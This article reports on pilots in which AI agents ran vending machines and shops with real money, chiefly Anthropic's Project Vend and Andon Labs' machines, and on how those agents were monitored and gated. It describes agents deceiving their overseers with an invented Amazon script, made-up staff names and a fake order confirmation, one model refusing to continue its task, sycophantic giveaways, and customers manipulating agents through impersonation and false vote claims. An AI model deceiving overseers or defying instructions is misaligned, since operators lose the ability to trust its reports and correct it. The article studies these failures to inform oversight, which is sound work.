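# AI agents given real money: what the pilots showed and how to raise their budgets in stages

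## Why give an AI agent real money?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as email, web browsing and payments. Since early 2025, companies and research groups have given agents real money to see what they do with it. The agents have run vending machines, a shop, a café, charity fundraisers and trading accounts. Most of these deployments are pilots, which are small trials run to learn from the results.

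Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with about ten staff, runs several of these pilots. Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023, and according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* its main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models work unsupervised. In Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile on the site of the start-up investor that backed it, the company says it is building a "Safe Autonomous Organization", a business that runs with no people in its decisions, and calls the safety that human oversight provides "a mirage". It plans to launch such businesses and enlarge them step by step while testing methods for controlling the AI inside them. Its accounts of the pilots should be read with some caution because it designs them itself and gains if AI-run businesses succeed, though the accounts do report many failures by its agents.

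Agents that can buy things have reached the general public. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that individual users previously needed a $100 plan, and that a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on which accounts its user connects. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta had launched a rival, Muse, on 8 September, and that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had previewed another on 21 October. The weakness that leads an agent to give away snacks in an office shop would be more serious in an assistant connected to many people's accounts, and a pilot can expose it while the sums are still small.

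### How an agent runs a business

By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and any checks its builders add. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with an AI agent running it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the agent's instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work the model could not do, such as filling the fridge.

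From there the work runs in a loop. A customer asks for a particular drink on Slack, an office chat service. The scaffold sends the model that message, its instructions, and the recent history, and the model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a web search for wholesale prices. The scaffold runs the search and passes the results back. The model may then set a price in the checkout system, write to the customer, and wait for the next message.

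A shop that runs for a month produces more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount it can take in at one time. The scaffold gives the agent a place to keep notes, such as the current balance and the income it expects. The agent relies on these notes for anything that happened weeks ago, but nothing guarantees that they are right, and an agent with a wrong note about its bank balance would base its spending on that note. When Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at *Fortune* send requests to an agent named Vendo before a conference, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

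Customers of the office shop paid through Venmo, a payment app, but the AI agent running the shop could not pay anyone itself. According to its report on the shop's second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always have to go through a human before a purchase. This is an approval gate, a point where an action waits for a person's agreement. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same gate on the vending machines the company ran in other offices. A gate on purchases does not cover other commitments, such as giving out store credit or promising someone a job, which bind the agent's operator before any money moves. Andon Labs later loosened the arrangement by giving the agent in its San Francisco shop a corporate credit card.

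OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first only for US users on its $100 plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. The user stores a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card. OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agent make purchases on its own, within limits they set on amount, category or period. Some merchants refuse purchases by agents. Amazon blocks them on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets.

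### What real stakes add

An operator can learn a lot from a simulation without risking money. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, is cheaper to run than a real one and much easier to repeat. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Anthropic gives this as a reason for opening a real shop, which exposed the company to situations it had not expected.

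The agent on one of Andon Labs' machines could see only people's display names on Slack. Customers noticed, copied an Andon Labs employee's profile, and persuaded the agent to resell them Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The approval gate stopped the order. A designer who had thought to simulate that trick would already have fixed the flaw.

Real businesses also deal with people who have no stake in the experiment's success. According to Andon Labs, as reported by Euronews (2026), the agent running its Stockholm café secured permits, found suppliers, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. The café then passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities. Petersson told the trade publication PYMNTS that simulated safety tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*).

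Another argument is that a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and real customers with real complaints should make that belief less likely. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The first phase of Anthropic's shop was partly staged: the agent's email tool sent no real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs concedes that constant red-teaming by customers, who deliberately try to make the agents fail, makes the setup somewhat less realistic. It says it may move to calmer settings if models become aware of how unusual their position is.

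*On Running a Real Business*, a post by the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, contrasts the agent's real lease and employees with the simulation it might have had. But a model can write this even if it would behave the same way in a simulation. Testing this would require running the same model in the same business with real and with pretend money. Neither of Anthropic's two reports contains that comparison, nor does the safety report.

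### What they cost

Agents lose money or fail to make any. By August 2025, Andon Labs had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods through seven machines, but none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. A company can easily bear losses at this scale, and an operator can cap them in advance by deciding how much money to put in.

Legal duties are harder to cap. At Anthropic's shop, the agent and a second agent acting as its manager were ready to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. After another employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. An agent is not a legal person, so somebody else has to answer for what it signs. Andon Labs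 dealt with part of the problem in its San Francisco shop by employing the staff itself, with guaranteed pay. But Emrah Karakaya of Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be responsible if something went wrong at an AI-run café in Sweden, according to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*.

Pilots with real money also affect outsiders. Employees who tease a shop agent at an AI company know they are dealing with an AI. A supplier who prepares a quote or an official who reads a permit application may not, and hasn't volunteered for research. After a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million, one Andon Labs agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms. A human reviewer stopped the message. It would have wasted only a few minutes of someone's time, but the total would be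 large if thousands of agents did the same. This complicates the case for real stakes, because the outsiders who never agreed to take part also make a pilot realistic. An operator can reduce the problem by telling them they are dealing with an AI, at some loss of realism.

### Testing, teaching and training

When people say an agent "learned" from running a shop, they could mean several things. If the pilot only tests a model, the model stays the same and people get a better idea of what it can do and how it misbehaves. Operators can also use what they learn from the pilot to rewrite the agent's instructions, add tools or tighten the rules. Engineers can go further and train the model on the record of what happened, adjusting its internal parameters so that it behaves differently next time even if it starts with no saved notes.

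The known pilots mostly tested agents and taught their operators. Before its second phase, for example, Anthropic had seen its agent quote low prices without checking them, so it prompted the agent to check prices and delivery times first and made the cost of each item permanently visible. Anthropic says it did not specifically train a new model to be a shopkeeper, and its earlier report mentions training that rewards sound business decisions only as a longer-term possibility. Andon Labs' safety report describes people and other models reading the agents' messages for signs of trouble, but it describes no training. The agent in San Francisco writes that it is learning by doing, but what it has gained is a set of notes. Unless someone trains the model on those notes, the same model would start again from nothing without them.

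Anthropic's shop did better in its second phase, but it also had newer models, better tools and customers who had begun to tire of haggling, so the improvement isn't evidence that a model learned business sense from experience. Good behaviour in a pilot also wouldn't automatically carry over to a model trained with profit as the reward, because that training would reinforce whatever made money, which can include misleading a supplier.

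### Restraint, and raising the stakes

Before handing over a larger sum, an operator most wants to know whether the agent will show restraint by keeping within set limits when breaking them would serve its goal and is within its ability. Suppose an agent runs a stationery kiosk for profit, and its operator has told it to spend no more than $200 on any one order. A supplier offers it a pallet of notebooks for $350 that would certainly sell for $600, and the agent's card would cover it. If the agent understands all this and still declines, or asks its operator first, it has shown restraint. Staying under the limit shows only inability if the bank refuses every payment above $200 or the agent has forgotten the offer by the time it places its orders.

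Suppose the agent gives a customer free notebooks after hearing a sad story. That is generosity, or perhaps sycophancy, a model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to at the expense of its task. The agent has given up profit, but it has not resisted a temptation to break a limit for profit. It may even have broken a limit by giving the notebooks away, as Andon Labs' agents did when they handed out discounts after explicit instructions not to. An agent that is soft with customers can look harmless, but its softness doesn't show what it would do with a credit card and a strong drive to hit a sales target.

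When a person must approve every payment, the agent cannot overspend, so a clean record is little evidence of restraint. The operator can still look at what the agent asks for and at the notes it writes to itself. Andon Labs reads its agents' private notes, even though it tells the agents that nobody else can see them.

Eventually, the only way to find out whether an agent respects a limit is to let it reach one it could cross, with a sum the operator can afford to lose. A graduated budget does this by raising the agent's spending authority in stages, with each increase depending on evidence from the stage before. Andon Labs says it will keep a person at the high-stakes steps until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand attempts to trick them. OpenAI's plan for its wallet is similar, with approval of every purchase now and delegation within limits later.

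Growth alone doesn't show that an agent's business has earned its expansion. Anthropic's shop spread from San Francisco to New York and London because employees there felt left out, and Anthropic joked at the time that the shop couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

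## Anthropic's office shop, 2025

Anthropic and Andon Labs named their office shop Project Vend. In the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the second, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reported the results that December. Anthropic kept changing the scaffold throughout, so the phases aren't clearly separated and it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one change.

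### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for checkout. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Andon Labs built the first version in about three days by taking the code of its simulation, Vending-Bench, and replacing the simulated sales with real ones, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview with the company's founders.

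Claudius was instructed that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and that it should not order far more than its space could hold, about ten of a product in each slot of the machine and thirty in storage. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesalers. In *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article about Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus calls this routing a precaution that turned out to be justified. Every order had to go through Andon Labs' staff, but Claudius could still lose money by pricing its stock badly.

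Axel Backlund, another co-founder of Andon Labs, had expected the agent to study sales figures and try out new snacks, but Anthropic's employees preferred to ask it for strange things on Slack. Claudius handled some of these requests well. It quickly found two suppliers of Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and when an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It refused to supply methamphetamine, medieval weapons or instructions for making harmful substances, but it was much more willing to agree to requests for lower prices.

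One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stocking decisions. Petersson has said he wanted the agent to handle requests roughly this way, stocking an item only if several people asked for it. That makes sense for ordinary requests, but this customer had offered more than six times the cost, so demand from others didn't matter. Claudius passed up about $85 before delivery and labour.

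Claudius rarely adjusted its prices to demand. It responded to high demand with a price increase only once, when it raised Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

The biggest losses came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and soon many others wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports that cube sales cut the agent's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. Requiring approval for purchases does little to prevent this kind of loss. A reviewer could reasonably approve buying cubes that dozens of people want, and the mistake comes later, when the agent sets the price.

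Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. It accepted codes that employees had made up, including one for 100% off. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says that a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by claiming it had already promised a discount. In the first phase, Claudius had no customer records to check such a claim against, only its own notes and the part of the conversation that still fitted in its context window.

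An employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius tended to agree with everyone, which may be why it agreed with the employee.

Anthropic reports that, for a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that Claudius itself sent money to the invented account. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, since Claudius could not pay anyone.

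Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests, and it thought better instructions and tools would fix many of the mistakes. Petersson also says the agent behaved like an assistant, although Andon Labs had tried to make it an entrepreneur. But sycophancy does not explain why Claudius passed up a chance to sell someone Irn-Bru for $100, since accepting would have pleased the customer. Claudius also had poor commercial judgement, which needs a different remedy from sycophancy.

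### The agent claims to be human

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee said so, Claudius replied in an annoyed tone and threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had phoned the company's main office to complain, and Backlund told it that Andon Labs didn't have a main office. Claudius then claimed to have signed its contract with the company in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

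The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a package. In response, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security, which never took place, at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

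Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. It says that parts of the setup were deceptive and that Claudius had noticed some of this, such as that it was using Slack when its instructions said it was using email.

An older Claude model had gone wrong in a similar way in the simulation. After ten days without sales, it decided to close its business, noticed that it was still paying a $2 daily fee, and drafted a cybercrime report to the FBI. When told to carry on, it replied that the business was dead and the matter was now for law enforcement. Backlund attributes the breakdowns in the simulation to very full context windows, which AI companies were not yet training their models to handle.

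The invented events are the most worrying part for anyone relying on the agent's books. Claudius threatened to drop the company that stocked its fridge because of a conversation that never happened, and it got out of the confusion by writing a second false event, a meeting with security, into its notes. An operator who later used those notes to reconstruct the shop's dealings would have found the meeting among the real entries.

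### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions and gave the agent better tools, most of them aimed at particular mistakes from the first month. It added no new defences against manipulation.

The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, so the agent no longer had to remember or look up the cost of a cube before naming a price. Claudius also got customer relationship management software, which sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. With records like these, an agent can check whether it promised somebody a discount last week.

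Another tool let Claudius create payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything. Suppose a customer asks for a custom-engraved lamp that costs the shop $60. If payment is due on delivery, the customer can haggle or walk away after the shop has already spent the $60 on something nobody else wants. When the shop collects payment first, it risks only losing the sale.

Claudius could already search the web, but now it could also open a browser and read prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. Anthropic told it to check both before responding to any request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer waiting times, which were more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among the most effective changes it made.

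A single agent might have ten Slack conversations going at once and had to switch between them whenever a message arrived, so service was poor. Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches that each handled one conversation but shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

A separate agent called Clothius handled custom clothing and other branded goods, with tools for putting images on products and ordering them. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which reads the figures off Anthropic's charts, the stress ball had a profit margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's own brand sold at a loss of about 50%. Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to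 engrave them itself.

According to The Decoder's reading of the charts, the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. By then it had a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and the profit figures combine all the machines. Anthropic says, a little more cautiously, that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated".

### The AI chief executive

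The most unusual change was to give Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Petersson says Claudius wasn't prioritizing the shop's finances, so Andon Labs had Seymour Cash monitor it and told the new agent in the strongest terms to put profit first. Seymour Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel just for the two agents.

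In one message, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on its revenue and told it that the chief executive had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Cash also reported that the quarter's revenue so far was $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The $64 error did no harm, but it is an odd one for an agent whose job was to oversee the finances.

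After Seymour Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Claudius also kept asking for permission to be lenient with customers about money. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred of these requests and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

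A refund costs a shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs it only part. If a shop sells $10 items and in one month gives 100 customers 20% off and refunds ten others, the discounts cost it $200 and the refunds $100. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, they cost $40 and $300, and the total rises from $300 to $340. Anthropic reports the changes at its own shop only as proportions, so the total there could have risen or fallen. Some of the refunds may also have been justified, for orders that arrived late or not at all, and a growing shop will have more of those. Still, Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive.

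The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", in capital letters and emojis. These chats used computing time and did nothing for the shop. Anthropic eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

Andon Labs saw something similar in a deployment where a chief executive agent supervised two others. Customers wanted refunds, but the company's staff, who processed them by hand, were slow to respond. In its private reasoning, the chief executive repeatedly described a "nuclear" payment crisis, and it produced many useless notes and tasks. In months of operation, however, Andon Labs never saw a subordinate agent overrule or get around the chief executive's decisions. If Claudius was equally obedient, customers kept getting favours because its boss, which usually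 said yes, had approved them.

### Why procedures worked better than a supervisor

Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to the two running on the same underlying model. According to Backlund, Seymour Cash would start out strict about margins, Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would then allow an exception. After some back and forth, the two would end up with the same opinion.

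Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, even though Andon Labs had pushed one of them hard to care about profit. When they talked to each other for hours, he suggests, their own messages crowded out information from the outside world, and they drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned in training. His hypothesis fits both the exceptions and the all-night conversations.

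A second check is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose that Claudius wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 bad requests. If its supervisor independently misses one bad request in ten, only one of the 100 gets past both agents. But if the supervisor is fooled by exactly the same stories as Claudius, all ten get through, and the second agent adds only its running costs. Seymour Cash was somewhere in between, since it refused more than a hundred of the requests that Claudius passed to it.

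Research suggests that even different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Answering exam questions is very different from negotiating over tungsten, but two agents running on the same model should have at least as much in common as two models from the same company.

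Upgrading both agents would not necessarily make the supervisor more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. An operator also cannot rely on disagreement between agents to reveal errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two models that consistently make the same error do not contradict each other. Seymour Cash's approval was therefore only weak evidence that a discount was a good idea.

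More recent Claude models have the same tendency. In experiments for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents running on the same model often made identical choices even when they had plenty of alternatives. In one exercise, 30 agents started building a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic also tried making one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference, and the games were bad either way.

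The mandatory price check gave Claudius a fact from outside the conversation before it promised the customer anything. The price on a supplier's website did not depend on the customer's story. Seymour Cash, by contrast, often heard about a customer only from Claudius, which by then had already taken the customer's side. Anthropic says it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, and compares procedures and checklists to an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Such procedures were especially useful to Claudius, which had abolished its discount codes and then forgotten or ignored that decision within days.

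Anthropic also credits the separation of roles. It thinks Clothius worked out better than Seymour Cash partly because Clothius had its own job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, seems to have gained a separate job later too. By June 2026, with a newer Sonnet model, it was running new projects, such as a mystery box for sale, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Backlund said that Claudius had become better at avoiding quotes that were too low, so it needed less supervision.

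The case for procedures is plausible, but it rests on the operators' judgement. Anthropic calls Project Vend a free-form experiment, and it introduced the price checks at the same time as other changes. A proper test would run the same model in several similar shops, some with the checks, some with the boss, and some with neither. The checks were also just instructions to the model. Customers would find it harder to get a price below cost if the software rejected such prices automatically.

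### Onions, a security officer and an election

A checklist also helps only with problems its author anticipated, and Anthropic's employees soon found others. A product engineer suggested the fixed-price onion contract, and Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically. It found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and suggested a fixed price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260 in all.

Under its terms, the engineer would buy the onions directly in January and the two sides would settle the difference. If onions then cost $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop would not handle the onions, so the deal amounted to a bet on their price. Anthropic reads the Onion Futures Act as banning such deals. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised as soon as another employee mentioned the law.

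Little money was at stake, but the normal safeguards would not have stopped the deal. The agents had researched the price, as the new procedures required. The chief executive, which was supposed to approve every financial decision, had written the terms itself. The plan involved no purchase, so it didn't have to pass the human check on orders.

After the report of shoplifting, Claudius first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer. When another employee objected that the wage was illegally low and that Claudius lacked the authority to offer the job, Claudius answered that the chief executive would have to approve it anyway. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, approved requests so often that this was a weak safeguard.

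While Anthropic was preparing to introduce a chief executive agent, Claudius ran a staff vote on what to call it. Petersson remembers one employee proposing the name Jimmy Apples and convincing Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had said all of his company's employees supported it. The name received 164,000 votes. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this too. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius, apparently losing track of what the vote was about, announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business.

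Accounts of the ending differ. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the chief executive post to Seymour Cash. Petersson remembers the human chief executive resigning the next day. The Decoder reports that Claudius stripped Seymour Cash of its power, but Anthropic and Petersson both describe a vote held before Seymour Cash took the post.

The election didn't cost any money. It would have been far more serious in a shop where the chief executive approves all spending, because anyone who convinced Claudius that they held the job would control the approvals. Anthropic could have prevented most of the trouble with a rule that counted one vote per Slack account and ignored claims about how others had voted.

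Newer models are less gullible in some settings. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, without being warned that one sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the stronger Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But the honest sources in that experiment kept contradicting the liar, while Claudius had only the word of someone who wanted to win.

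Other employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, or persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji. When employees began to lose interest, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try a machine in their own newsroom.

### The machine in 2026

Claudius had no payment interface in either phase, so the 2025 results show a lot about how it set prices and made promises but very little about how it would have used a bank card.

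Andon Labs later loosened this arrangement. In the June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that the agents could buy things from Amazon by operating a computer themselves. He also described a recent case in which Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because it would handle the order itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message in time, so it completed the purchase and reported that it had just placed the order. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, and that they would need to talk about its job. Claudius hadn't defied the order in this case, because the order was a chat message and could not stop a payment already under way. If two agents can spend the same money, the payment system needs a way for one to block the other's purchases.

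At a *Fortune* conference that same month, Petersson said the machine was doing so well six months after it opened that it had started to become "a bit boring", Lichtenberg reports. After a year, he said, he didn't think humans could do much better. The first claim roughly matches the steady profits from October 2025. But in December 2025, Anthropic said the agents still needed a great deal of human support to stock the shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers.

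The comparison with humans is the operator's opinion, and Petersson gave no figures to support it. He has an interest in the answer, since by then his company was running a shop and a café with AI agents in charge. Testing his claim would require putting a person in charge of the same fridge, with the same customers and the same amount of help from Andon Labs' staff.

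## Vending machines whose customers set out to cheat them

Anthropic's employees were mostly teasing Claudius, but its shop still lost money to them. Andon Labs ran similar machines in other offices, where customers tried to trick the agents every day. In late 2025 Anthropic let journalists in a newsroom try too. These two cases give the most detail on how people talk an agent out of its operator's money and which safeguards work.

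### Watching seven machines

Andon Labs' seven machines were in the offices of AI companies and related firms. By August 2025, more than 500 people had used them, and the agents had run on six different language models. Sales were small, at $14,000 or roughly $28 a user, but customers and agents chatted a great deal. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes how the company monitored those chats.

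Staff read almost every conversation between the agents and their customers on Slack. But the agents also produced far more reasoning, tool requests and messages to one another than staff could read, so Andon Labs had other language models read these. These oversight agents ran alongside the shop agents and reported obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, each read only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlapped so that a boundary would not cut a suspicious exchange in two.

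An overseer that sees so little often cannot tell whether an agent is telling the truth. Suppose a customer asks on Thursday about a keyboard she ordered on Monday, and the agent replies that it is on its way. If the agent never contacted a supplier, the reply is false, but an overseer could learn that only by reading three days of messages. Andon Labs therefore went back over the logs periodically. It split them into long overlapping chunks, each big enough to fill the context window of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), and asked that model to look for misbehaviour.

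The company also messaged its agents every day, asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. It told agents that ran on reasoning models to summarize their reasoning, because some otherwise sent only tool requests and their reasoning stayed hidden. Andon Labs concedes that a more capable model could work out that people read these summaries and leave its real motives out.

Nearly all of this monitoring lets people see what an agent has done but does not prevent it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Petersson said Andon Labs had begun experimenting with stronger measures. In some trials a trusted model edited an agent's replies before customers saw them, and in others the company blocked a reply to see what the agent would do next.

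### Happy Hour

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a Happy Hour in which it sold everything for $1, including expensive special orders. A customer asked whether that included a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The agent said yes and added the truck to an order with three tungsten cubes and a $10 bundle, for a total of $14. Another customer had persuaded it to include trust and business scores out of ten in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent was working much harder to raise these scores than to make a profit.

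A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark said he saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit, which would have been harmless. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it agreed that 1,000 credits of $50 each came to $50,000.

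The agent sold Ben $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also deducted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders, which left him with $48,987 of credit without having paid any money. That is about three and a half times what all seven machines had sold by then.

The shop would have lost money only as Ben spent the credit, and the amount would have depended on the prices he paid. If the shop normally charged $10 for an item that cost it $8, honouring the credit would have cost about $39,000. At Happy Hour prices, when $1 of credit bought a tungsten cube, it would have cost many times more.

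Somebody eventually asked the agent whether its Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message asking for guidance, and estimated that the goods it had sold for $40 would cost $493,345. It also described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash and warned that the business might go bankrupt without it, although the agent had let him pay that bill with credit.

The agent then cancelled Happy Hour orders, so the $493,345 is almost entirely an averted loss, meaning money that an agent agreed to lose but didn't because a person or a rule stopped it. Customers at an AI company could treat the cancellations as the end of a joke, but a stranger with a written offer and a receipt might have insisted that the shop honor the deal.

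Andon Labs says that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking whether its plan is feasible, can effectively counter exploitative requests. Here the reminder came only after the agent had sold a truck for $1. A rule in the payment software would have been more dependable. If the software had blocked sales of credit below face value, Ben could have bought no more than $1,000 of credit for $1,000. A rule against buying credit with credit would at least have made him pay.

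### The $5 MacBooks

The customers who got MacBooks for $5 had to do less persuading than Ben, because their copied Slack profile made them look like Andon Labs staff. Even an agent with excellent commercial judgement might have obeyed what looked like an instruction from its operator. Andon Labs considers the incident a failure of the scaffold and admits that it could easily have been prevented with more foresight.

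The approval gate stopped this order but let most things through. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that staff were lenient and stepped in mainly when somebody had badly fooled the agent into trying to buy something like a $6,000 titanium cube. When the interviewer asked where he would put a human check first, he chose outgoing emails, where it would catch orders to suppliers as well as embarrassing letters. Neither check would have protected goods already in stock, such as Claudius's tungsten cubes.

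### Invented tools and colleagues

The agents also deceived people. Backlund asked one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It replied that an internal script logged in to the company's account, filled a cart, and stopped at the last page so that a person could press the button. No such script existed. When Backlund said so, the agent said he couldn't see it because it ran on a back-end server. When he asked for the script's name, the agent called it amz_cart_stager and listed its inputs and outputs.

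Backlund warned the agent that if it lied, Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down, and asked whether it was completely sure. The agent did not answer the question. It offered to stop filling carts in advance, then asked for someone with a card to buy a $299 Apple Watch.

Another agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Petersson complained to it that its prices favoured the company's own staff and asked who kept them fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team of four, including a compliance officer, and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. When he asked for their names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate any, then made up four. When Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, the same model gave him a link to a document that did not exist, summarised the findings, and claimed to have emailed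 him a copy. It had noted in its reasoning that it had no such file and could not send email.

Andon Labs points out that deception can be hard to distinguish from forgetfulness. An agent may say that an order is on its way because the true status has dropped out of its context window, or because it forgot to check. The pricing team and the inspection are clearer cases of deception because the model wrote that it lacked the information before it gave a false answer.

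In the podcast interview, Backlund described another case, in which staff confronted an agent about an order it had never placed and asked for the confirmation. The agent wrote a fake one, emailed it to itself, and forwarded the email to them. Earlier in the interview, Petersson had summed up the forthcoming safety report by saying that the monitoring had found nothing concerning, which is hard to reconcile with the fake confirmation. Backlund, however, thought the agents' lies lacked clearly bad intentions but found some of them "somewhat concerning".

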